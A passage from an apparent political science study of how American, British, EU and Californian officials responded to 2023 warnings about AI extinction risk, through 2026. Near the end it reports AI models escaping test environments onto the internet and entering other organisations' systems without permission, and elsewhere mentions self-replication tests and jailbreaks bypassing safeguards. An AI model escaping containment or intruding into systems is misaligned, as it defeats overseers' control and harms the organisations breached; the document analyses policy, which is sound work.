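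Companies above the threshold had to tell the government what they were training or planning to train, who held the finished model and how they protected it from theft. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology 270 days to write guidelines for these tests. In the meantime, companies had to report any tests they had already run for dangers including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and "self-replication or propagation".

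Altman had told senators in May that regulators should test whether a model could copy itself and escape. The order included that test but not the licence he wanted to attach to it. A company that found its model could replicate itself had to report this and describe what it had done about it, but the reporting duty did not give officials the power to stop the model's release.

### A defence law from 1950

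A president needs a statute authorizing demands for information from private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to ensure that industry could supply the armed forces. The act also lets the government collect information for studies of the country's industrial base.

The choice of law affected the reasons officials could give. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent (Federal Register, 2024). It placed the rule among its regulations on industrial surveys. The bureau said that manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers were already using AI, and that American defence companies would need the most capable models to keep up with foreign rivals. The reports would help the government decide "whether action is necessary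 to stimulate development" of such models.

The signatories of the pause letter had wanted to slow the development of these models. Eighteen months later, officials were justifying a safety measure partly as a way to find out whether the country had enough such models. The bureau also wrote about accidents, theft and misuse by terrorists, and it kept the question about self-replication. But it had to connect each of these dangers to national defence, because that was what the statute covered. Salter's Canadian auditors faced a similar limit, since they could not consider the terrorist threat as a reason for new powers.

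In practice the bureau asked for little. It had sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, just inside Biden's 90-day deadline. Under the proposed rule, a company planning a large training run in the next six months would send an email each quarter, then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau expected between zero and fifteen companies to qualify, and estimated that the paperwork would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It noted that the threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The rule was easy to accept because hardly any companies would have to comply yet. It was still a proposal when Biden's successor revoked the order in January 2025.

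Biden did use emergency powers for one measure. He wanted American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks, so he relied on a law that gives presidents wide economic powers during a national emergency. He used the emergency Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious hacking and did not declare a new one over AI. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75* (2023), the White House presented the order to Congress as an additional step in dealing with the 2015 emergency.

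### Advisers and drafters

Some of these provisions closely resemble advice from outside the government. On 19 September 2023, six weeks before the order, Jeff Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). Alstott, who had previously worked in the White House, is an information scientist at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government. He proposed that owners of large computing clusters report them to the government. He also suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a duty to protect models from theft, but the order's drafters used that threshold for reporting.

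He also went much further, recommending that independent experts assess the most powerful models before training, during training and before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. The government could then hold back a model until its developers had fixed the problems. Biden's order does not require independent approval. The drafters may have thought such a requirement unwise, but even if they had wanted one, a statute for collecting information would have been a poor basis for it.

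The press later reported that RAND had done more than testify. In a letter to RAND, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated Politico's account that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in the part of the order that contains the reporting duty (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). RAND's spokesperson had described its role more modestly, as giving initial recommendations for some provisions.

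Cruz is a hostile source who accused the administration of using AI safety as a pretext for censorship. He also wrote that the order contained all six of Alstott's recommendations, but it left out the power to hold models back. Still, he and RAND both accept that RAND's advice reached the drafters. The White House might have written a similar order without RAND, since officials may have asked for its help because they already shared its views.

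Cruz also objected to RAND's funding. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* records a $10.5 million gift in October 2023 from a foundation that supports work on risks from advanced AI. Because the gift came in the same month as the order, it is weak evidence that money determined what the drafters wrote, but RAND was clearly close to people who took the warnings seriously.

RAND's leaders did not support every proposed remedy. Defense Daily reports that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told senators in the spring of 2023 that it would be "very difficult" to negotiate an international pause that anyone could verify. It is far easier to get a company to report on its own computing cluster. Experts had already dropped the measures they thought governments could not enforce before their advice reached the White House.

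### A research team inside the British government

The British institute grew out of an industrial policy announced a month before the extinction statement. Computer Weekly reports that the government announced a taskforce on foundation models in April 2023 and gave it £100 million. In a later statement to Parliament, a minister described the original aim as helping the country to "adopt the next generation of safe AI".

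The emphasis then moved towards risk. In June the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth became chair, and the UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research a key focus for the months before the summit. The organisation became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that the institute kept the safety research while the department took over the search for new uses of AI in public services. The warnings therefore cannot explain why the money existed, but they probably help explain what Hogarth's team spent it on.

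British officials also had to narrow the subject. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a UK government guide for participants, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Officials picked two of the many possible harms: misuse, such as help with a biological attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and to each country's own policies.

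This definition has no numerical threshold, and what it covers changes as the technology does. That suits a research team, which can test the newest models, but it would work badly in a law because a company could not be sure from month to month whether it had to comply.

Recruitment was quick. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that when Hogarth arrived, a department of about 1,500 civil servants employed only one researcher with experience of frontier AI (three years). By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the *Fourth progress report* (2024) of the AI Security Institute (a name it adopted in February 2025).

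Several of the people who had issued the warnings helped officials respond to them. Yoshua Bengio joined the taskforce's advisory board, alongside the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety, which had released the extinction statement, became a partner, as did Alstott's team at RAND. Salter describes scientists and officials as separate audiences, but some people here belonged to both. Their task changed from asking the world to take extinction seriously, as they had in May 2023, to finding out whether a particular model could help someone carry out a particular attack.

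The UK government still used grand language when it launched the institute. In the foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the minister called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute's stated mission, according to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was the narrower one of preventing "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. Researchers can make surprises less likely by examining models early, though they cannot promise to prevent extinction.

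In April 2024 the institute tested several models that were already public. It examined how useful they were for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, how well they worked as autonomous agents, and how well their safeguards prevented misuse. Even basic "jailbreaks", instructions designed to bypass the safeguards, succeeded.

### Testing by invitation

The institute could not compel a company to hand over a model. In a document from the UK Parliament, it described itself as "not a regulator itself". After the summit, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the government would not introduce an AI bill in that session, and pointed to the companies' agreement on testing before release.

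The leading companies had promised "deep model access" in 2023. By May 2024 the institute had announced one pre-release test of a model. That month, a committee of MPs found that some developers had not let the institute test their models in advance, Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. The MPs wanted the next government to name any company that had refused. Research Professional News reports that they also praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team, so their complaint was about its access rather than its competence.

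The institute's access to models then improved without any new law. Officials credited its reputation, though they expected promised legislation to make it easier to work with more companies (Hersey, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, 2024). A year later the tests were still voluntary, and a minister told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* describes the institute as a "bridge" between science and policy, and reports that seven other countries set up institutes of their own.

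An inspector needs both the authority to compel companies and the ability to run independent tests, and each government had obtained only one of these. American officials could require companies to report, but the reports contained the companies' own tests. British researchers ran tests themselves, but only on models that the companies chose to share.

### What did the officials accept?

On Salter's first question, officials mostly handled AI by ordinary methods. The Commerce Department asked for public comments on its rule. Hogarth's taskforce followed the Treasury's usual spending controls and its ministers answered to Parliament, although he liked to call it a start-up.

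It is harder to tell whether officials believed the threat was existential. Officials in both countries listed loss of control among the dangers, which they could have left out if they had thought it absurd. But if a president or prime minister asked for a rule about self-replication, an official could write it whether they privately expected extinction or considered it science fiction. Such documents show what an agency will work on but little about what its staff believe.

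Officials accepted only the testing, reporting and research parts of the proposed solution. Biden's officials found new uses for existing presidential powers, and the British institute received money and staff but no legal authority.

### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer a way to compare how officials and others described the danger. They chose 25 American texts from government bodies, technical experts and the press, and labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They counted how often each code appeared and noted which ones appeared together. They took most of the codes from securitization theory and added others after a first reading.

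They adapted a scheme from research on climate policy to distinguish two kinds of securitization from each other and from normal politics.

| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based securitization | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people describe the problem | Direct harm that endangers the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm later | Something people can measure and manage |
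| What they propose | Defence against the threat | Better management and greater resilience | The best balance with other goals |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs |

The clearest contrast in Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's study is between Biden's order and a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress. "Regulation" makes up 20.32% of the codings in the order and 3.34% in the commission's report, while "militarization" makes up 1.60% and 10.67%. They conclude that the commission presented AI mainly in terms of threats, especially from China, while the White House presented it as a set of risks to manage.

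They class the extinction statement as threat-based, with humanity as the referent object. If they are right, by the time the claim reached the White House it had changed from a claim about a threat to one about a risk, and national security had replaced humanity as the referent object. The first change is less certain than the second, because the extinction statement names no emergency measure.

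The percentages also seem to reflect a text's subject at least as much as its author's attitude. An executive order consists largely of instructions to agencies, so it will contain plenty of regulation whatever its author fears. A commission on national security will write about armies because that is its job. Among the government texts the article discusses, the highest share of "militarization", 43.7%, is in a report by the Congressional Research Service, whose role is to brief legislators, not to raise alarms. The article reports no check on whether a second person would have coded the passages the same way.

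Time and party also complicate the comparison. Four years and the arrival of ChatGPT separate the two documents, and most of the threat-based government texts date from Donald Trump's first term. The authors consider whether party explains the pattern better than the type of institution does, but conclude that they have too few texts to tell. Their emphasis on institutions gets slight support from the fact that people from the same small circle contributed to both documents, yet the results read very differently. Matheny (2023) told the Senate in *Artificial Intelligence* that he had been a member of the commission, and the organisation he led later advised on the order.

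### Was this just regulation?

Arguably, none of this is securitization. Governments have long made companies report on dangerous products, and a quarterly email does not look like an emergency measure. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells largely accept this. They write that reporting rules like Biden's fit within normal politics and are standard for medicines and aircraft. In their view, governments would probably need to securitize AI only if they wanted to register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability.

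The order's wording supports the sceptic. Biden wanted an approach that "addresses AI's risks without unduly reducing its benefits", and in the scheme above such a trade-off is a mark of ordinary politics. The reporting duty did not require developers to keep any safety margin.

Some of the order's opponents described it as out of the ordinary. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act well beyond its purpose, since earlier presidents had used it for shortages and production crises. If so, he did bend the usual rules, but probably more because Congress had given him no AI statute to use than because of the warnings about extinction. Presidents in that position often look for an older law they can use.

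Another answer to the sceptic is that security politics does not always involve emergencies. Olaf Corry, who later co-wrote the criticism of "existential security", proposed in 2012 that much of climate policy follows a distinct logic, which he called "riskification". According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's explanation of his account, officials concentrate on the conditions that might produce harm instead of asking whether survival is at stake. They plan for the long term instead of taking emergency action, and the work never ends because nobody can remove the risk entirely. The British institute fits this description well, since each new model gives it more to test.

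Lingevičius (2025), in *Fortifying Digital Europe*, uses riskification to study the European Union's AI policy. The Union presents that policy as a matter of markets and rights and excludes military uses from it. Lingevičius argues that the Union's concern with risk still reflects worries about security, which it addresses through methods that include regulation, formal assessments and "technocratization". On this reading, drawing up a list of risks also means making a political choice about whom to protect and from what. He finds that the European policy aims to protect fundamental rights, democracy and safety, whereas the extinction statement was concerned with protecting humanity.

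It is hard to know where to stop applying the concept of riskification. As Lingevičius notes, the Union also has risk-based rules for food and floods, but few people would call food inspection a security policy. The word "risk" is therefore not enough to show that officials have securitized an issue, and a researcher should look at who handles the issue and under what law.

By that test the American order was mixed. Its requirements for companies were ordinary, but it relied on a defence statute and gave security officials a say in its most important number, the 10²⁶ threshold. The Commerce Secretary could change that threshold without going back to Congress, after consulting the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence.

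## Whose acceptance changed policy?

By early 2024, the United States required developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government, Britain had a team testing such models, and the European Union had agreed on binding rules. No leading company had announced a pause, and Congress had not created a licensing agency. The problem with identifying the audience that mattered by who acted is that this method would give an answer after any outcome. It points to presidents and prime ministers here, but it would have pointed to Congress if Congress had passed a licensing law.

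### Naming the audience before looking at the result

A researcher who finds out who acted and then calls them the decisive audience is arguing in a circle. No case could count against the claim that the decisive audience's acceptance changed policy, because an audience that refused would never be called decisive.

Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, similarly argues that after thirty years, securitization theory hardly explains why some speakers succeed and others fail. George W. Bush persuaded Americans to see the attacks of 2001 as the start of a global war, while Franklin Roosevelt, a better orator, struggled to convince them that Germany was an imminent threat. Identifying the decisive audience afterwards does not explain this difference.

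To avoid identifying the audience from the outcome, a researcher can first name the measure, then use laws, budgets and ownership to establish who had the authority to grant it, and only then ask what that audience and the others accepted. Balzacq's test already works back from the speaker's goal to those who can grant it, but does not require that they be identified independently of the outcome. Researchers studying 2023 already know what happened, but others can check their answer because, for example, Congress's power to create an agency does not depend on whether it created one.

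This identifies who could agree, but not why they did. Floyd criticizes Salter on this point, noting that the government might have launched a new policy regardless of the threat. Her own test is based on the reason the actor gives, and Biden's order passes because it names the evasion of human control as a danger. But Floyd also accepts that actors may invoke a threat for status or funding, so a stated reason needs support from other evidence, such as early drafts and the timing of decisions.

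She would object to calling a president an audience, because on her account a leader who takes outside advice and then acts on a threat is the securitizing actor. The label matters little for this comparison, since the leader's decision needs explaining either way.

### Five measures compared

| Measure | Who could authorise it | What they did | What others accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause in training | The AI companies, or governments if the companies refused | No leading company announced a pause, and no government ordered one | Most Americans supported a pause in polls; scientists disagreed |
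| American licensing agency | Congress, with the president's signature | Two senators published an outline; Congress never voted on it | OpenAI's chief executive asked for it; the public favoured regulation in general |
| Reporting duty in Biden's executive order | The president, under an existing defence law | Biden ordered it | Outside experts advised the drafters; few voters gave AI much thought |
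| British AI Safety Institute | Ministers, using money they already controlled | Sunak set it up | Scientists joined it, and companies let it test some models |
| EU rules for the most capable models | The European Parliament and the member states | Both adopted them | The Commission's president repeated the extinction warning; some European developers objected |

Two of these measures, the American reporting duty and the British institute, needed only the acceptance of executive leaders and their officials. They could act quickly because they chose measures already within their power. Both measures were modest and fell short of what most of the warnings had asked for.

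Public support explains much less. The pause failed despite majority support in several American polls, while the reporting duty went ahead without any popular campaign for it. Voters therefore did not have to demand a measure for it to go ahead. They may still have had to tolerate it, but none of the five measures faced a clearly hostile public, so these cases cannot show whether tolerance was necessary. A better test would be a measure that leaders wanted and most voters opposed.

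Voters did decide a related matter in November 2026. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres, of which 40 went against the industry. In a ballot measure, voters authorise the policy themselves, so the popular audience gives formal as well as moral support. These votes were about buildings in the voters' own towns and counties, not about extinction.

Scientific authority was more plausibly necessary, at least for getting leaders to listen. Sunak and von der Leyen both quoted the extinction statement, which would have meant little without its signatories. But heads of companies had signed it too, and Sunak had met three of them in person, so it is hard to say whether Bengio's signature or Altman's carried more weight. Congress heard the same warnings and passed no law. Evidence that a leader dismissed the scientists and acted anyway would count against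 their authority having been necessary.

### Did the companies get what they wanted?

A different explanation is that the warnings served the AI companies. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares these companies with the tobacco companies of the 1950s, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead directed attention to future harm. In early 2023 the AI Act threatened the industry's profits, and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. In his account, talk of extinction made those problems look small and implied that only the makers of AI could control it.

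Kayser-Bril notes that an American government document from 2016 and a Commission document from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023, as his explanation would predict, von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement and moments later praised the companies' voluntary rules. But ChatGPT also appeared between 2021 and 2023, and he has no document showing that the companies planned the change. He thinks executives more likely saw how well the story worked than met in secret to agree on it.

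Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* reviews what the heads of the largest technology companies had said by late 2024. Elon Musk was the only current leader among them to say explicitly that AI might cause extinction, though most of them should have been spreading that fear if it helped the industry. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven. Altman had become more cheerful as OpenAI grew, saying in 2023 that he did not think everyone would go extinct.

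This is good evidence against a conspiracy of the whole industry. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a few laboratories gained, because Nvidia sells chips to all of them and would not benefit from a licence that keeps out small developers.

The five outcomes only partly matched what the companies wanted. The companies avoided a compulsory pause, and Britain tested their models by invitation. Biden's order "built on" voluntary commitments by 15 companies, according to The White House (2024). But Altman did not get the licensing agency he asked for, and the EU adopted binding rules despite objections from Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

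A researcher could better judge how much the companies mattered by comparing two versions of the same text with a record of who objected in between, and a 2026 case allows this. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that President Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after several technology executives objected, and signed a narrower order on 2 June. Trump said only that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", but the sequence is stronger evidence of company influence than anything in the public record of Biden's order.

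### Bills in progress and rivalry with China

The AI Act owed much to its early start. O'Brien and Miller reported in July 2023 that European lawmakers were already negotiating it while the White House was still collecting voluntary promises. But neither the American nor the British government had a bill in progress, so an early start cannot explain the American order or the British institute.

Having a bill does not guarantee a law, either. Canada's government introduced an AI bill in 2022 and proposed changes in 2023 to cover general-purpose systems, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The most useful comparison would be between legislatures that already had bills when ChatGPT appeared but differed in how much they heard the extinction warnings. If they all added similar rules for powerful models, the warnings probably made little difference.

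Rivalry with China is harder to test as an explanation because people have used it to argue for opposite policies. Biden's officials used it to defend the reporting duty, while many in Congress saw it as a reason to avoid strict rules. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump gave it as his reason for refusing a slowdown. The explanation has to be made more precise before it can account for either action or inaction.

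One way to tell whether rivalry or the warnings moved a government is to look at whose companies its measures burdened. A government moved mainly by rivalry would probably favour measures that hold China back, such as export controls on chips, and avoid those that slow its own companies. A government moved by the warnings would probably accept some burdens at home. In 2023 Washington asked very little of its own companies, which suggests that rivalry limited what American leaders would accept. The EU imposed more, but most of the companies affected were American, so its measures don't show much willingness to accept burdens at home either.

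In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht adds that talk of rivalry is itself an attempt to persuade someone. He uses "securitisation" more narrowly than the Copenhagen School, to mean the transfer of decisions about AI from civilian and commercial bodies to national security ones. In 2025, he argued that many people treated this transfer as inevitable because it suited them. Leading developers could hope for protection from new competitors, defence firms for long contracts, and safety advocates for an argument that Republicans would listen to.

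When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, the company stressed its geopolitical value, while Trump, by Leicht's account, talked almost entirely about civilian risks and benefits. Rivalry with China therefore does not influence every leader in the same way, so researchers need to find out who raised it, with whom, and whether the listener took it up.

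### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 failed in 2024 even though the legislature and, in most polls, the public supported it. The bill would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee their development.

A bill needs a majority in both houses and the governor's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Under the procedure used here, the legislators and the governor were therefore both on the list of audiences before anyone voted. Someone working backwards from the result would now call the governor the decisive audience, but might have credited the legislators if he had signed.

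The legislators accepted the bill easily. California Compute records that the state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May. Both houses approved the final text in August.

Public acceptance is harder to measure, because almost every pollster had a stake in the result. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gave people arguments from both sides and found 59% in favour of the bill and 20% against. Support was 71% among Democrats, 51% among independents and 44% among Republicans. After critics questioned its polling, the institute wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. The new poll, reported in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, found that more than six in ten voters supported the bill.

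AIPI later found 65% in favour and 25% against, in *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*. The *California Likely Voter Survey*, which used its own description of the proposal, put support at 77%.

Other wording produced the opposite result. In an August poll, likely voters read, among other things, that burdensome rules might drive companies and jobs out of California. Only 28% then supported the bill, and 46% opposed it. Measured support for the same bill ranged from 28% to 77% in one year. The poll written with Ball is the most trustworthy, because people who disagreed about the bill had agreed on the questions. It suggests real but soft support, which a well-funded opponent could hope to wear down.

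Scientists disagreed in public. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, another of the field's best-known researchers, opposed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom explained his veto in a letter to the state Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public, and that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. But he objected to singling out the largest models because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give people a "false sense of security" while holding back useful innovation. He also wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems were developing.

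Judged by Salter's questions, Newsom accepted that there was a catastrophic threat, though he did not mention extinction, and that new rules were needed, but he refused this particular remedy. The Canadian transport minister had responded in much the same way to the screening agency's request.

Newsom's letter does not show whether those were his real reasons. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry, and Obsolete concludes that Newsom gave in to it. He could have written the same letter whether he wanted to please the companies or honestly disliked the bill.

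The law Newsom signed a year later, in September 2025, also selects developers by the computing power they use, so he cannot have found that feature unacceptable in itself. The new law asked much less of the companies, which suggests that the weight of the duties mattered more to him than how the earlier bill chose its targets. It remains unclear whether he was worried about innovation, the companies' opposition, or both.

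The veto of SB 1047 is strong evidence that public support and a willing legislature are not enough to change policy. It also shows that a leader can use scientific authority to justify waiting as well as acting. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading experts would help the state work out its own approach, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Li was one of those experts.

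### What survived 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Neither issuing nor revoking the order required a vote. By July 2024 federal agencies had reported completing every task due within 270 days, and the revocation could not undo what they had already published. But the companies' duty to report depended on the order, so it ended.

The British institute lasted longer, although no statute protected it either. Sunak's Conservative government had created it, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 the new government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. Rachovitsa regards this as a sharp turn in British policy. She points out that the institute replaced "societal impacts" with the vaguer "societal resilience" in its public materials, and argues that it now deals only with security risks.

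Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who announced the new name, also said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", so the change did not mean that ministers had stopped believing in the danger at the centre of the 2023 warnings. The harms that were given lower priority were mostly those that critics of the extinction warnings had wanted governments to address, such as unequal treatment. A measure without a statute is easy for the next leader to reverse, but the institute's survival shows that the next leader may not want to.

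The American institute changed more. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and later changed the name again to include "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. In November 2026 PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Because the request was informal, Congress had nothing to vote on, and people who worried about the center's independence had little to appeal to.

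International support weakened as well. In February 2025 France hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit and called it the AI Action Summit. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, says the organisers removed discussions of risk rather than just giving them less time. Discussion of companies' safety frameworks moved to hotels around the city, the international report on AI safety was given a back room, and delegates heard from the opening address onwards that existential risk was science fiction. Von der Leyen, who had quoted the extinction statement in 2023, announced a €200 billion investment fund.

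Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, apparently for different reasons. Observers thought the Americans disliked its language on diversity and inclusion. The British government said the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Ó hÉigeartaigh belonged to the community that had expected Paris to continue Bletchley's work and was clearly disappointed, but the refusals are documented. Governments could lose interest without breaking a commitment because the Bletchley Declaration had created no duties.

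The EU's rules for the most capable models took effect in August 2025, during this change of mood. The Commission could not cancel them by itself, because amending the AI Act requires the agreement of the Parliament and the member states. Kayser-Bril says that von der Leyen later pushed to weaken much of the Act, but she had to persuade the same institutions that had passed it.

These cases suggest that formal support is fragile without a statute. They provide less evidence about the value of a mobilised public, because none of the three measures had one. The AI Act has lasted so far without one.

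### The White House Accord

In 2026 Trump, who had revoked Biden's order, began asking companies for some of the same things. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, called the order he signed on 2 June a "marked change" from his largely hands-off approach. The order invited developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models, up to 30 days before release according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). It dealt mainly with cybersecurity and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, which Altman had requested three years earlier.

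Trump resisted for most of September before going further. Garekar reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, but that the president and his allies dismissed the concerns as overblown or self-serving. On 25 September, in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position.

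Four days later Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, they agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team to check that those controls work;
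- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal requirements, but it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

The accord and Biden's order have opposite weaknesses. Biden's reporting duty had the force of law, but companies reported only their own tests. The accord calls for outside auditors, but each company chooses and pays its own, and no regulator can punish a company that does not hire one. The companies were the authorising audience for the accord, as they had been for the pause letter. This time they agreed, perhaps because the accord did not ask them to stop anything. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing oneself.

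By December the commitments had deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, says that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Whether they meet these deadlines will be the first evidence of how far a moral obligation binds them. In the meantime, the president or any of the companies could withdraw without breaking a law.

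### A change in context

The same man held the same office in January 2025 and September 2026, with much the same powers and the same dislike of regulation, so something else must have moved him. Balzacq offers an answer by treating context as a cause in its own right.

By the autumn of 2026, AI models had begun to do some of what the warnings described. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc".

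The text of the accord supports this explanation. It says companies should ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, as models had just done. This remedy fits those incidents much more closely than it fits the extinction statement.

Greater capability alone would not have been enough, because AI also improved quickly between the Bletchley and Paris summits while governments lost interest in its risks. RUSI noted that models had made astonishing gains in mathematics and coding in the three months before the Paris meeting. A higher test score is easy to celebrate, but when a model breaks into another company's computers, officials can point to a specific victim and date. The Copenhagen School listed the nature of the threat among its facilitating conditions for this reason. Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted that a major incident might make governments pay attention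 again.

Company leaders were also asking for a slowdown, public concern had grown, and elections were five weeks away when Trump signed the accord. Comparing several governments would help separate these causes. If countries with no election due also tightened their policies soon after the incidents, and aimed at the same kind of failure, context would be the better explanation. Even if the incidents explain why Trump acted, they may not explain why he settled for promises, which probably had more to do with his view of China and the companies' resistance.

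Trump's conduct also weakens the claim that leaders must accept scientific authority before they act. He rejected the scientists' most serious warnings but still agreed that companies should submit to outside checks. Visible failures seem to have partly replaced the expert signatures of 2023 as a reason for leaders to act.

### The midterm elections

Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. But The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

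That figure probably overstates how much AI mattered. NBC's pollsters named the subject, which Gallup's did not, and they asked about AI and data centres together. A loyal Democrat could also call the issue a major factor without having considered voting for anyone else. Still, such a result is hard to imagine in 2023.

Politicians may respond to the campaign money more than to the poll. According to Gage, groups that wanted stronger safeguards spent $44.4 million through political action committees focused on AI, while the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Hashim reports that the industry's main group lost the only competitive race it entered, and he expects members of Congress to fear it less. Organised groups can give weak public opinion more influence than it had in 2023 by making legislators believe that they could lose their seats over a vote on AI.

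Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. That would be close to what Altman asked senators for in May 2023. By Hashim's early count, Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, so they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate.

They would also need the president's support. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, notes that Trump can veto any federal law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Hashim's projection gave Democrats at most 261 representatives, so Trump could stop a bill much as Newsom stopped SB 1047. Hashim thinks the scale of the defeat may make Trump more willing to sign. If he does, a later president would have to persuade Congress to repeal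 the law, and could not cancel it on the first day in office as Trump did with Biden's order.
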